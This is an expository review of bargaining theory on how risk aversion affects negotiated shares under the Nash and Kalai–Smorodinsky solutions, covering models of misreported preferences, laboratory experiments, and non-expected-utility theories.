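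If all the unions become more cautious, the employers have to concede faster to keep them willing to wait. The cautious employers have all given in by time 0.44, and the unions slow their own concessions sooner. A risk-neutral employer's expected output falls from about 0.358 to 0.356. The cautious employers are no worse off, because they still expect what they would get by conceding immediately.

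The change in this example is tiny, but Osborne proves that it always goes in the same direction. When some members of one population become more cautious, the less cautious members of the other population lose, provided that those who became more cautious give in before the end and keep their place in the ranking by caution. Osborne attributes this to a standard feature of equilibria with randomised strategies. Each side concedes at the speed that keeps the other indifferent, so a change in the unions' preferences first alters the employers' behaviour.

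The two-population version has other equilibria, including some in which everyone on one side gives in at once. Osborne selects the equilibrium that survives if each party thinks there is a small chance that its opponent will concede at the start. The model also leaves out compromise between the two demands, which is how most negotiations end. It is therefore better evidence for the claim that the theorem depends on the bargaining process than for the claim that caution usually hurts the other side.

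### Claiming to be less cautious

The models so far assume that each party knows its opponent's utility function, or at least how the possible functions are distributed. In practice, a party could try to hide its risk aversion. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes between using a bargaining solution to describe how negotiators behave and using it to advise them, as an arbitrator would. An arbitrator needs to know the parties' preferences, and the parties have a reason to misreport them.

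In one of Kıbrıs's examples, a country joining the European Union bargains over the tariff, between 0 and 1, that it will charge on imports from the EU. If the country has a square-root utility and the EU a linear one, the problem is the same as in the running example, and the Nash solution is a tariff of one-third. The country could raise the tariff to one-half by persuading an arbitrator that its utility was also linear.

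Economists study this incentive with a distortion game, in which each party reports a utility function and the Nash solution for the reported functions determines the division. According to Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, Mordecai Kurz first used the technique in work on the taxation game that he and Aumann had devised. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when the parties are dividing a single good and may report only concave utility functions, each does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other reports.

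This follows from risk sensitivity. Every increasing concave function of a share is a concave transformation of the linear function, so any other permitted report makes a party look more risk-averse and gives its opponent at least as much as the linear report would. This holds whatever the opponent reports, so the linear report is a dominant strategy. When both parties make it, the reported problem is symmetric and they split the pie evenly. The same argument works for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which is also risk-sensitive.

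In the running example, the square-root party raises its share from a third to a half by lying. The risk-neutral party already reports truthfully and cannot gain by lying. Gómez describes the result as biased towards the more risk-averse party, because that party has more room to misrepresent its preferences. But the bias is relative to the honest Nash division, and someone who thinks risk aversion should not affect the shares would prefer the outcome with lying.

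The even split depends on the rule that reported utility functions must be concave. Gómez accepts that an arbitrator could impose this rule, but sees no reason for a party willing to lie to stop at risk neutrality when there is no arbitrator, since it could claim to love risk. Gómez's version of the game allows this claim, but if the reports produce a non-convex set of utility pairs, a coin toss decides who gets everything.

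No report is then best in all circumstances, and the possible equilibria are all the divisions that give both parties at least as much true utility as the coin toss. The risk-neutral party values the toss at half the pie and the party with square-root utility values it at a quarter, so the cautious party can get anything from a quarter to a half.

For example, suppose the square-root party reports honestly and the risk-neutral party reports the risk-loving utility 1 − √(1 − x), where x is its own share of the pie. The two reported utilities add up to 1 at every split, so the Nash solution gives each party a reported utility of one-half. The square-root party therefore gets a quarter of the pie and its opponent gets three-quarters. If both had reported honestly, the square-root party would have got a third.

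When the reported set is convex and each report runs from 0 to 1, the Nash solution never gives a party a reported utility below one-half. A report therefore works like a demand, because a party can choose a function that reaches one-half only at the share it wants. The party that commits to a report first has the advantage. The square-root party can secure almost half the pie if it commits first, and a risk-neutral party can get almost three-quarters if it does. This advantage disappears when reports must be concave, because each party's best report is then the same whatever the other reports.

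With several goods, the parties can misreport which bundles they prefer as well as their attitudes to risk. Kannai showed that if everyone knows how the parties rank the bundles, each party does best to report the least concave utility function that fits its ranking. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, allowed the parties to report any increasing concave function and connected the outcomes to those of a competitive market in which both parties have the same income. With only one good, equal incomes buy equal shares, as in Crawford and Varian's result.

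Misreporting preferences is harder when the parties bargain directly than when they report to an arbitrator. Suppose they exchange offers, negotiations might break down, and the square-root party claims to be risk-neutral. Its opponent could test the claim by offering 33 cents. To keep up the pretence, the square-root party has to reject the offer, perhaps several times, and each rejection risks losing the deal. It is less willing to take that risk than a risk-neutral party would be.

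In Osborne's war of attrition, by contrast, less cautious parties have an incentive to appear more cautious. Osborne extends the model so that each party first chooses between two demands, both greater than half the output, and then waits for the other to give in. Suppose the more cautious parties chose one demand and the less cautious parties chose the other. Opponents could then tell who was cautious, and would concede faster to the cautious parties to keep them willing to wait. Less cautious parties would therefore want to make the cautious parties' demand, so this can't be an equilibrium.

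With demands of two-thirds, a risk-neutral party expects a third of the output if its opponent knows it is risk-neutral. If its opponent mistakes it for a square-root party, it can hold out to the end and expect about 36%. Cautious parties do not benefit from a bolder reputation in this model either. If the share of bold people in their own population grows, opponents are more likely to take them for bold, but the cautious parties' expected payoff stays the same and the bold parties' payoff falls.

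## What laboratory experiments found (from 1986)

Experimenters can't see how risk-averse someone is, so early bargaining experiments assumed that everyone's utility was linear in money. According to the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*, this did not persuade game theorists. Nash's model attributes every difference between two bargainers to a difference in their utilities, so an experiment that assumes identical utilities leaves out the only differences the model allows.

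Experimenters can measure each subject's risk aversion separately and then match cautious subjects with bold ones. They can also design a bargain in which risk aversion should make no difference and see what else affects the outcome. Experiments of the second kind came first, and they showed how much factors other than risk aversion influence the outcome.

### Bargains in which risk aversion should not matter

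In 1979 Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of subjects bargain over lottery tickets. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes the rules. A subject with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. Both subjects got nothing if they failed to agree in time. The Nash solution to such a game gives each side half the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth and however risk-averse the subjects are.

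Subjects who knew only their own prize settled very close to half the tickets each. When both knew both prizes and the prizes differed, agreements clustered around an equal split of the tickets and a split that gave both subjects the same expected winnings. With prizes of $20 and $5, equal expected winnings require giving 20% of the tickets to the subject with the $20 prize and 80% to the other. Economists call such conspicuous divisions focal points. Under Nash's theory, learning the other side's prize should have no effect, because it doesn't change either subject's utilities.

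In follow-up experiments, agreements near 20–80 appeared only if the subject with the $5 prize knew about the other subject's $20 prize. The shift disappeared when subjects knew how many chips the other side could win but not what those chips were worth, even though they could have made the same arguments about chips as about dollars. Roth took this as evidence that the effect is partly social and depends on which demands both sides find credible.

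Roth and Schoumaker then tried to create such expectations. Each subject played 25 games for a prize of either $40 or $10. The first 15 were against a computer, though the subjects didn't know this. In one group the program let the $10 players have nearly 80% of the tickets, and in another it let everyone have half. In the remaining games, the subjects bargained with people from their own group, who could see their recent results. The groups reached different divisions, although everyone was playing the same game.

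### Cautious subjects against bold ones

In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (1985, published in a journal in 1988), Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker tested the effect of risk aversion in three experiments. They added a third outcome to the lottery game. The winner still got a large prize, but the loser now got a small one, and both got some other amount if they failed to agree. Roth and Rothblum had shown that the Nash solution to such a game favours the cautious party if disagreement pays more than the small prize, and the bold party if it pays less.

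The subjects first made a set of risky choices, typically between $5 for certain and a lottery that paid either $16 or $4. Choices like these can provide the disagreement utility used in the Nash formula. If $4 has a utility of 0 and $16 has a utility of 1, then $5 has a utility of about 0.12 for someone with a square-root utility function and 0.08 for someone risk-neutral. Roth reports significant differences between subjects even over these modest sums.

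The experimenters then matched more risk-averse subjects with less risk-averse ones in pairs of games. In one game of each pair, disagreement paid more than the small prize, and in the other it paid less. The theory predicts that the more risk-averse subjects will get better terms in the first game than in the second. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that they are simply poor negotiators, who should do badly in both games.

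The results went in the predicted direction, but Murnighan and colleagues call the confirmation modest and found that focal points mattered more at these stakes. Roth allows that larger prizes might strengthen the effect of risk aversion. But the classical models attribute all the variation in outcomes to attitudes to risk and none to what the bargainers know about each other's prizes, so they don't predict the larger effect of focal points.

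For sums like these, though, the theory predicts only a small effect. Suppose the prizes are $16 and $4 and disagreement pays $5. The Nash solution gives a party with square-root utility a 51.7% chance of the large prize against a risk-neutral opponent. If the small prize is $5 and disagreement pays $4, the chance is 47.9%. The difference is less than 4 percentage points. By comparison, when one party's prize is $20 and the other's is $5, moving from an equal split of the tickets to equal expected winnings shifts the division by 30 points. The weak result is therefore a reason to doubt that risk aversion matters much in small bargains, but not to doubt the direction of its effect.

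The third outcome also has a drawback. Roth notes that nearly all the known ways people depart from expected utility involve trade-offs among three or more outcomes, so they can't occur in a game with two. They can occur in these three-outcome games and in the choices used to measure risk aversion.

### Caution or pessimism

When a failed negotiation leads to a court or an arbitrator, the least that a party will accept depends on its beliefs as well as its attitude to risk. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, gives the example of a dispute that will end with an award of 100 or 200, both equally likely. A risk-averse party with square-root utility would settle for 146, while a risk-neutral party would want 150. But if the risk-averse party puts its chance of the higher award at 54%, it will also want 150. Earlier experiments that inferred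 risk aversion from people's willingness to settle are open to the objection that pessimistic but risk-neutral subjects would have behaved the same way.

Dickinson therefore measured both. The subjects, in 63 pairs, first took a test devised by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. The test has ten choices between a safer lottery, which here paid $4.00 or $3.20, and a riskier one, which paid $7.70 or 20 cents. The chance of the higher amount rises with each choice, and a more risk-averse person switches to the riskier lottery later.

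Each pair then bargained over $2 in each of 15 two-minute rounds. If they failed to agree, both subjects got nothing in five of the rounds, and a computer divided the money at random in the other ten. The random division was even on average, with a standard deviation of 15 cents in five rounds and 60 cents in the other five. Subjects saw a hundred sample draws and stated what they expected to get from a draw, with a small reward for accuracy.

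Pairs failed to agree in 18% of rounds when disagreement left them with nothing, and in about 60% when it led to a random draw. The average subject was slightly risk-averse but optimistic. When the draw was more variable, the two sides' average expectations added up to about $2.35, though they had only $2 to divide. Optimistic pairs disagreed more often, but risk aversion had no significant effect on disagreement.

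The experiment called one side sellers and the other buyers. In the rounds that ended in agreement, more risk-averse sellers settled for less. Dickinson estimated that a seller with square-root utility got about 6 cents less than a risk-neutral one. The estimate for buyers was not statistically significant and had the opposite sign to the one predicted.

The Nash solution would cost the square-root seller 33 cents against a risk-neutral buyer if disagreement left both with nothing. The 6-cent estimate isn't quite comparable because it covers all rounds, including those with a random draw, where the theory predicts a smaller effect. But even with both beliefs and risk aversion included, the statistical model explained only about 3% of the variation in settlements.

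Some of the optimism may have come from the suggested bargaining range shown to each subject, whose midpoint would have given that subject $1.25 of the $2. Dickinson accepts that the ranges could have influenced subjects' expectations. In a second experiment without such ranges, 52 pairs divided $20 by a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and their expectations of a random draw were accurate on average.

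In this second experiment, more risk-averse responders were willing to accept less, as the theory predicts. But when rejection left both sides with nothing, the average responder turned down offers of up to about $6. Risk aversion can't explain this, because the responder faced no gamble. When rejection led to a random division, the average cutoff rose to $7.43. The random division was worth about $10 on average, and roughly $9 to someone with the responders' average measured risk aversion, so many responders would accept less than their risk aversion alone would explain.

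### When one side bears the risk

Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, tested White's prediction that a party with a risky payoff will negotiate a larger payment. Pairs drawn from 48 students bargained over a pie worth €20 on average, whose actual size they learned only after agreeing. They had four minutes to agree on a fixed payment to one of them, and the other, the residual claimant, would get whatever was left. Both got nothing if they failed to agree.

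The students played ten rounds with changing partners and five kinds of pie. Each possible size of pie in the table was equally likely. Afterwards the experimenters found each student's certainty equivalents for six lotteries and used them to estimate a power utility function. They also asked what payment a neutral arbitrator would consider fair.

| Possible sizes of the pie (€) | Average agreed payment (€) | Fair payment, according to recipients (€) | Fair payment, according to claimants (€) | Rounds without agreement |
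|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.16 | 9.96 | 9.92 | 4% |
| 16, 20 or 24 | 9.68 | 10.33 | 9.44 | 6% |
| 16 or 24 | 9.61 | 10.29 | 9.44 | 15% |
| 12, 20 or 28 | 9.09 | 9.88 | 8.42 | 10% |
| 12 or 28 | 8.80 | 9.58 | 8.06 | 19% |

As White's model predicts, claimants kept more of the average pie when it was riskier. As Nash's theory predicts, more risk-averse recipients agreed to smaller payments, and more risk-averse claimants agreed to pay more. The estimates imply that a recipient with square-root utility got about €1 less than a risk-neutral one, and that a claimant with square-root utility paid about 50 cents more. For a riskless pie of €20 and a risk-neutral opponent, the Nash solution predicts that square-root utility reduces a party's share by €3.33.

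Almost every pair split the riskless €20 pie evenly. This is a problem for the theory, because the students differed in measured risk aversion and the Nash solution therefore predicts a range of divisions. Yet in a regression that lets the effect of the claimant's risk aversion vary with the riskiness of the pie, the estimated effect is largest for the riskless pie. Because so many pairs split that pie evenly, the estimate must come from a few unusual agreements or from extending a straight line fitted mostly to the risky rounds. The significance tests are also not very reliable, because students met only others in their own matching group and there were only four groups.

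The less risk-averse claimants gained from a risky pie, although Embrey and colleagues had expected the more risk-averse ones to gain most. Among claimants no more risk-averse than a person with square-root utility, the average certainty equivalent of an agreement was 63 cents higher when the pie was risky. The more risk-averse claimants had no significant gain. One possible reason is that recipients couldn't see how risk-averse a claimant was and paid everyone a typical premium, which was more than the less risk-averse claimants needed. In the journal version of the study, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2021) emphasise that recipients bargained weakly when the pie was risky.

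These gains count only completed agreements. If failed talks count as zero, the average claimant earned about €9.40 with the riskless pie and €9.10 with the riskiest one, so the larger share did not make up for the additional disagreements.

A compromise between two ideas of fairness explains the average payments about as well as risk aversion does. Recipients thought roughly half the average pie was fair, while claimants wanted compensation for their risk. In every row of the table, the average agreed payment is within 26 cents of the midpoint between the payments the two groups called fair. But the students gave their views on fairness after bargaining, so the deals they had reached may have influenced those views.

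In eight further sessions with new students, claimants sometimes chose between two kinds of pie before bargaining. They chose the safer one about two-thirds of the time. The main exception was the choice between a certain €20 and a pie with three possible sizes, where slightly more than half took the risk. That pie can turn out to be exactly €20, in which case an even split of the average leaves both sides with the same amount. Claimants who took the riskier pie tended to be less risk-averse, which fits the earlier finding about who gains from risk.

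Claimants in these experiments could not share the risk with the other side. Bone, Hey and Suckling (2000), in *A simple risk-sharing experiment*, studied pairs who could. An earlier experiment had suggested that people pass up efficient ways of sharing risk because they want equal amounts once the outcome is known. Bone and colleagues found little sign that fairness was the reason. Their subjects also had to choose which risky prospect to share, which seems to have distracted them from dividing it efficiently. Unequal risk aversion can therefore have less effect than the theory predicts even when nobody objects to an unequal deal.

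### Small stakes and noisy measures

Laboratory bargains are usually over a few dollars, and it is unclear how much anyone's utility should curve over such small amounts. Someone with $1,000 in the bank whose utility is the square root of total wealth would get only about a cent less than half of $20 against a risk-neutral opponent. Subjects who are noticeably cautious in the laboratory must be treating the experiment's money separately from the rest of their wealth, or be cautious for some other reason, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how they would bargain over a salary or a house.

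Measured risk aversion also depends on how the experimenter collects the data. In two experiments reported in *Pay Every Subject or Pay Only Some?* (Anderson, Freeborn and McAlvanah, 2019), subjects were less risk-averse when only some of them would be paid. Random errors in such a measure tend to make its estimated effect on bargaining too small. Embrey and colleagues also left the most extreme estimates of risk aversion out of their regressions. This removed 19 of the 214 agreements and may have excluded some of the most cautious subjects.

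Noisy measures of risk aversion can't explain the even splits of the riskless pie, though, since observing those splits doesn't require measuring risk aversion. A better defence of Nash's theory is that the students didn't know each other's attitudes to risk, whereas the theory assumes they do. The games with lottery tickets avoid this problem, because each side's share of the tickets is also its utility. But risk aversion should have no effect in those games, so they can show that the theory is incomplete but can't test its predictions about risk aversion.

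None of these experiments tests whether Nash's axioms are a good standard of fairness. They show what people agreed to, and a cautious person may accept a smaller share without thinking it fair. The question about a neutral arbitrator comes closest, and both groups named almost exactly half for the riskless pie. But the question did not mention anyone's attitude to risk, so the answers don't show whether the students would have thought it fair for a cautious person to get less.

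## Risk attitude separated from diminishing marginal value (1990–2021)

The party with square-root utility in the running example gets a third of the dollar, but its utility function could describe two different people. One finds each extra cent less valuable than the last and has no special dislike of risk. The other values every cent equally but dislikes uncertainty for its own sake. Expected utility theory gives both the same utility function, so we can't tell from the original theorem which trait costs the party 17 cents.

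Volij and Winter raised the difficulty that attitudes to risk affect a division with no risk in it. The falling value of money might matter when two people divide a guaranteed sum, but it is harder to see why a dislike of uncertainty should. To separate the two traits, economists have used theories that describe each with its own function.

### A theory with no curve for money

In Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk, published in 1987, utility is linear in money, and a party's attitude to risk depends on how it weights probabilities. A chance p of winning $100 is worth g(p) × $100, where g rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If g(p) = p², a coin toss for $100 is worth $25.

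When a lottery has a guaranteed minimum, the party counts the minimum in full and weights only the chance of getting more. A coin toss between $50 and $100 is therefore worth 50 + ¼ × 50, or $62.50. In general, if G(t) is the probability that a lottery pays more than t, the lottery's value is

∫ g(G(t)) dt.

A party is risk-averse if g is convex and risk-loving if g is concave. One party is more risk-averse than another if its g is an increasing convex transformation of the other's. Whatever the shape of g, a sure $80 is worth twice as much as a sure $40.

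The party with g(p) = p² makes the same choices as the square-root party when each lottery pays a single prize or nothing, because both value a chance p of $100 at p² × $100. They value other lotteries differently. The square-root party values the coin toss between $50 and $100 at about $73, roughly $10 more than the other party does.

### When the penalty disappears

Suppose two parties whose preferences follow Yaari's theory divide a dollar and may also agree on a lottery. If both are risk-averse, neither values a lottery at more than their own average winnings from it, so the two utilities from any agreement add up to at most 1. Dividing the dollar without a lottery can produce every pair of utilities that adds up to 1. The set S is therefore the same triangle however risk-averse the parties are, and the Nash solution gives each of them 50 cents.

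Volij and Winter conclude that changes in risk aversion have no effect in this case. Against a risk-neutral opponent, the party with g(p) = p² gets half the dollar, while the party with square-root utility gets a third, even though both would pay the same amount for any all-or-nothing ticket.

Attitudes to risk matter again when both parties love risk. They would rather gamble for the whole dollar than split it, so an efficient agreement is a lottery that the first party wins with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. If f and g are their weighting functions, the Nash solution maximises the usual product, with probabilities in place of shares: f(p)·g(1 − p). Suppose the first party is risk-neutral, the borderline case, and the second has g(p) = √p. The second party then wins only a third of the time. If it were very slightly risk-loving, it would win almost half the time.

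So a party that becomes more risk-loving gets worse odds, and its opponent gets better ones. Under expected utility, two risk-lovers toss a fair coin however much they love risk. Greater love of risk raises a party's utility from every lottery, just as greater risk aversion under expected utility raises its utility from every certain share (on a scale from 0 to 1). Volij and Winter compare the effect to a tax because, in both cases, the opponent gets part of the increase under the Nash solution. The risk-lover in the example still values its one-in-three chance of a dollar at 58 cents, so it has no reason for regret.

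All this assumes that the Nash product is still the right rule for such parties, and Volij and Winter argue that it is. The zero and unit of dual-theory utility are as arbitrary as those of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so scale invariance is justified in the same way, and the other axioms don't depend on how the parties evaluate lotteries.

### Delay and breakdown give different answers

When two of these risk-averse parties take turns making offers and disagreement only causes delay, their shares again don't depend on their attitudes to risk. If each discounts by 10% a round, the opening party gets 52.6 cents and the other 47.4. A party of Yaari's kind has utility that is linear in money, so it can become more risk-averse without changing any of its choices among sums at different dates. This comparison therefore avoids the dispute between Roth and Osborne about patience.

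If each rejection might end the talks, every rejection is a gamble. To the party with g(p) = p², a share y that it will receive only if the talks survive another round is worth δ²y, where δ is the probability that they survive. It therefore accepts a share of 1 − x, when it could counter-offer and keep 1 − y, if

1 − x = δ²(1 − y).

The same condition holds for the square-root party, so the two get the same shares, which approach a third as the chance of breakdown shrinks. A dislike of risk alone can therefore restore the full penalty, even when the marginal value of money does not diminish.

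Volij and Winter show that delay and breakdown are not interchangeable, although under expected utility the two games have the same equations if the discount factor equals the probability of survival. Their calculation for breakdown uses power weighting functions such as p², because with most others a party's attitude to one more round depends on how many rounds it has already been through.

They regard the choice between the two theories as an empirical question, and the existing experiments don't settle it. In the lottery bargains of Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, a strict deadline meant that a late counter-offer might leave both sides without a deal. The bargaining was therefore much like the game with breakdown, where both theories predict that risk aversion is a disadvantage.

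### Objections and counter-objections

Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, define the Nash solution without utility numbers. Their definition starts from physical agreements, such as shares of a dollar, and each party's preferences over lotteries between an agreement and no deal. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, explain this definition as an exchange of arguments.

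One party objects to a proposal by demanding a better agreement and threatening steps that would end the talks with some probability. The threat is credible if the party would rather run that risk for the better agreement than settle for the proposal. The other party has a counter-objection if it would rather run the same risk and keep the proposal than give in to the demand. The solution is the agreement at which every objection has a counter-objection.

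In the running example, suppose someone proposes an even split. The risk-neutral party demands 60 cents and threatens a 16% risk of breakdown. The threat is credible because an 84% chance of 60 cents is worth 50.4 cents to that party. The square-root party values an 84% chance of 50 cents at only about 35 cents and would rather take the remaining 40 for certain, so it has no counter-objection and the even split fails.

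The same tactic doesn't work at the Nash division of 67 and 33 cents. The risk-neutral party would run a risk of up to 11% to get 75 cents, but the square-root party would run a risk of up to 13% to avoid falling from 33 cents to 25. Zeuthen compared such limits in 1930.

For parties with expected utility, the definition leads straight to the product. Set disagreement at zero, let x* be the proposal and x the demand, and let p be the probability that the talks survive. The first party's objection is credible if p is above u₁(x*)/u₁(x), and the second party can counter it if p is at least u₂(x)/u₂(x*). Every such objection has a counter if the first ratio is no smaller than the second, which means that

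u₁(x*)·u₂(x*) ≥ u₁(x)·u₂(x).

Osborne and Rubinstein prefer this definition because they see no straightforward way to interpret the product of utilities, which they treat as a technical device. *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining* (Bastianello and LiCalzi, 2018) interprets the product without relying on preferences over lotteries. In the simplest case, each party independently accepts a proposal with some probability, and the product is the probability that both accept. The curve then describes how likely a party is to accept a given share, and a party that is likely to accept small shares gets less.

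The effect of risk aversion also has a short proof in terms of objections. Suppose two risk-neutral parties split a dollar evenly, the second becomes more risk-averse, and, contrary to the theorem, its share rises to 60 cents. The first party can object by demanding the old split and threatening an 18% risk of breakdown, since it prefers an 82% chance of 50 cents to a sure 40. Even when it was risk-neutral, the second party would have preferred a sure 50 cents to an 82% chance of 60. Being more risk-averse strengthens that preference, so it has no counter-objection. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the general case this way.

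In their version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which also concerns caution, the solution doesn't change if a party becomes more afraid to press for anything better than the solution but keeps the same attitude to worse agreements. The solution already survived all of that party's credible objections. The party now has fewer of them, and it can still counter every objection it could counter before.

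They also describe a game, devised by J. V. Howard, that leads to the Nash solution even if its organiser doesn't know the parties' preferences. The first party names an agreement y, and the second names an agreement x and a probability p. With probability 1 − p, the game then ends without a deal. Otherwise, the first party chooses between x for certain and y with probability p.

The first party will choose x only if p is no more than u₁(x)/u₁(y). The second party's expected utility is then at most u₁(x)·u₂(x)/u₁(y), so it names the x with the largest Nash product. If the first party has asked for more than x gives it, p is below 1 and the deal is at risk. The first party therefore does best to name the Nash solution, and the second names it too, with p = 1. The parties must know each other's preferences. In the running example, the square-root party gets its third without being asked to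 report a utility function, which it could falsify.

For parties of Yaari's kind, this definition and the Nash product give different divisions. The definition's objections involve only all-or-nothing gambles, over which the party with g(p) = p² makes the same choices as the square-root party. The party with g(p) = p² therefore gets a third of the dollar under the definition of Rubinstein and colleagues, but half under the Nash product.

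Volij and Winter restored the Nash product for these parties by changing the definition so that a party that objects must threaten to destroy a fraction of the money instead of risking the whole deal. The risk-neutral party would accept losing up to 17% of the money to raise its share from 50 to 60 cents. The other party would accept losing up to 20% to avoid falling from 50 cents to 40, so the even split stands.

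Delay works like a threat to destroy part of the money, while a chance of breakdown works like a threat to the whole deal. As the loss from each rejection shrinks, the game with delay leads to the second definition, and the game with breakdown leads to the first. *The Time-Preference Nash Solution* (Dagan, Volij and Winter, 2001) defines a solution from the parties' attitudes to delay, without restricting their attitudes to risk. Whether pure risk aversion puts a party at a disadvantage thus depends on what its opponent can threaten.

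### Two kinds of caution in one formula

A real bargainer may have both a curved utility for money and curved weights for probabilities. Houba, Tieman and Brinksma (1996), in *The Nash- and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution for Decision Weight Utility Functions*, assume that a party values a chance p of a share x at w(p)·u(x). They show that under the definition based on objections, the solution maximises

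u₁(x)^(w₂′(1)) · u₂(1 − x)^(w₁′(1)).

The slope w′(1) measures how much a small departure from certainty matters. If the slope is 2, a 1% risk of breakdown counts as a 2% risk. Each party's slope is the exponent on its opponent's utility, so a party that exaggerates small risks gives its opponent more weight.

At the solution, the ratio u′(x)/(w′(1)·u(x)), which is boldness corrected for decision weights, is the same for both parties. The ratio can be low because a party has much more to lose than another cent is worth to it, or because the party exaggerates small risks.

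The table shows the share of a dollar that a cautious party gets against a risk-neutral opponent. The last two columns differ only for parties that distort probabilities.

| Cautious party's value for a chance p of y | Its certainty equivalent for a coin toss for the dollar | Its share under the definition based on objections | Its share under the Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| p·y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
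| p·√y | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| p²·y | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| p²·√y | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Only the weights near certainty matter for the share in the third column. A party that asks for slightly more can afford only a small risk of losing everything, so it never has to consider a coin toss. Houba and colleagues illustrate the formula with disappointment aversion, a theory by the economist Faruk Gul in which

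w(p) = p/(1 + (1 − p)β).

If β = 1 and utility is linear, the party values a coin toss for the dollar at 33 cents, whereas the party with weights p² values it at 25 cents. But both weighting functions have a slope of 2 at certainty, so each party gets a third of the dollar.

Experiments often find probability weighting functions that are steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. Someone with such a function might overpay for lottery tickets and still be a weak bargainer. With linear utility and a weighting function whose slope is 5 at certainty, this person would get about 17 cents of the dollar against an opponent who does not distort probabilities. Two people with the same weighting function and the same utility function would split the dollar evenly.

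The formula may be hard to connect to an actual process of offers. With most weighting functions, the bargaining game with a risk of breakdown changes from round to round, and Houba and colleagues doubt that the usual link between that game and the Nash solution can be extended to parties with such functions.

The two kinds of caution can have opposite effects. In *The Effect of Decision Weights in Bargaining Problems*, Peters and Köbberling (2003) study parties with rank-dependent utility, which combines a curved utility for money with Yaari's weights. They find that in a large class of problems under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a party gains if its opponent's utility function becomes more concave but loses if its opponent applies more cautious weights.

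Decision weights can help the party that applies them, as in a lottery for an indivisible prize. Suppose losing is no better than disagreement. Under expected utility, each party then has an even chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk. But if the first party is risk-neutral and the second weights a chance p as p², the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires p = (1 − p)², where p is the first party's chance. The second party wins about 62% of the time, because it needs that chance to reach the same fraction of its best case as the first party reaches with 38%. A review of *The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems* gives the same intuition, that such a party may insist on larger probabilities for good outcomes.

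For these parties, the set of utility pairs need not be convex, so there may be no single agreement that maximizes the Nash product. Even where there is one, a party can gain or lose when its opponent's weights become more cautious. A decade earlier, Safra and Zilcha (1993), in *Bargaining Solutions Without The Expected Utility Hypothesis*, considered a wide family of alternatives to expected utility and found no general rule about the effect of risk aversion. In one of their examples, making one party more risk averse hurts its opponent.

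### Losses below a reference level

Some people are cautious because they treat anything below a certain amount, their reference level, as a loss. Jonathan Shalev studied parties whose reference level is the share the solution gives them, and who weight each cent below it more heavily by a constant factor. He proved in 2002 that this kind of loss aversion leaves the Nash solution unchanged.

Suppose two parties with linear utility split a dollar evenly, and the first then starts to value each of its first 50 cents twice as much. Losing the whole deal now hurts it twice as much, but so does giving up a single cent, and it would therefore take the same risk of losing the deal to keep its 50 cents. Apart from scale, its utility function is now the same as in the earlier example, where each cent beyond the fiftieth counted half as much, so again only its Kalai–Smorodinsky share falls.

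The result depends on utility being a straight line below the reference level. Peters (2021), in *Risk aversion for losses and the Nash bargaining solution*, allows any concave shape there. In one example, the first party values each of its first 25 cents five times as much as before and every other cent the same. This raises its loss from a breakdown, measured from the even split, from 50 cents to the equivalent of $1.50, but doesn't change the value of an extra cent near that split. Its share falls from 50 cents to 25.

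However, if breakdown becomes worse for both parties in the same proportion, the agreement stays the same under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Peters uses this property as an axiom, together with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a condition about new options. Under that condition, if a party was getting less than its best case, adding only agreements that are better for that party than its old best case shouldn't change the solution. Only the Nash solution satisfies all five axioms. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails the condition about new options, because a better best case changes the fraction that each party receives.

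A lower reference level can be a disadvantage. If the first party in Shalev's case counted only sums below 25 cents as losses, again at double weight, the Nash solution would give it 37.5 cents. Breakdown would be worse for this party than for one with no loss aversion, but giving up a cent at 50 would be no worse.

### Caution about poor deals and caution about no deal

Parties with ordinary expected utility can also differ in how they feel about risky deals and about losing the deal. Rausser and Simon compare two such parties by their elasticity of utility, the percentage by which a party's utility rises when its share rises by 1%. This elasticity equals boldness multiplied by the share, so for the utility y^b it is b at every share.

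Suppose the Nash solution would give one party a share x against some opponent. A second party in its place would get more than x if and only if the second party's elasticity at x is higher than the first's.

One of their figures shows why the height of the utility curve doesn't settle this comparison. In a numerical version, the first party's utility rises in a straight line to 0.8 at 45 cents, then in another to 1 at a dollar. It splits the dollar evenly with an opponent that has the same utility function. A new party then takes the first party's place against the same opponent, with utility that rises in a straight line to 0.98 at 55 cents, then in another to 1 at a dollar. The new party's curve is higher at every share between zero and a dollar, as it would be if the new party were more risk-averse about every gamble. But its elasticity at 50 cents is 1, compared with 0.22 for the first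 party, and the Nash solution gives the new party 55 cents.

The new party is more cautious about gambles in which every outcome is above 45 cents, but bolder about gambles that could leave it with nothing. It would give up a sure 45 cents for a 90% chance of 55, and the old party would not. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which compares the heights of the curves, gives the new party only about 47 cents, so the change in attitude that raises its share under the Nash solution lowers it under this one.

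The reversal described earlier, in which a party more cautious about almost every gamble gets more against every opponent, also occurs with smooth utility functions. Rausser and Simon find a tougher party of this kind for any smooth, strictly concave utility function inside the family they study, however small the range of very bad outcomes they exclude from the comparison.

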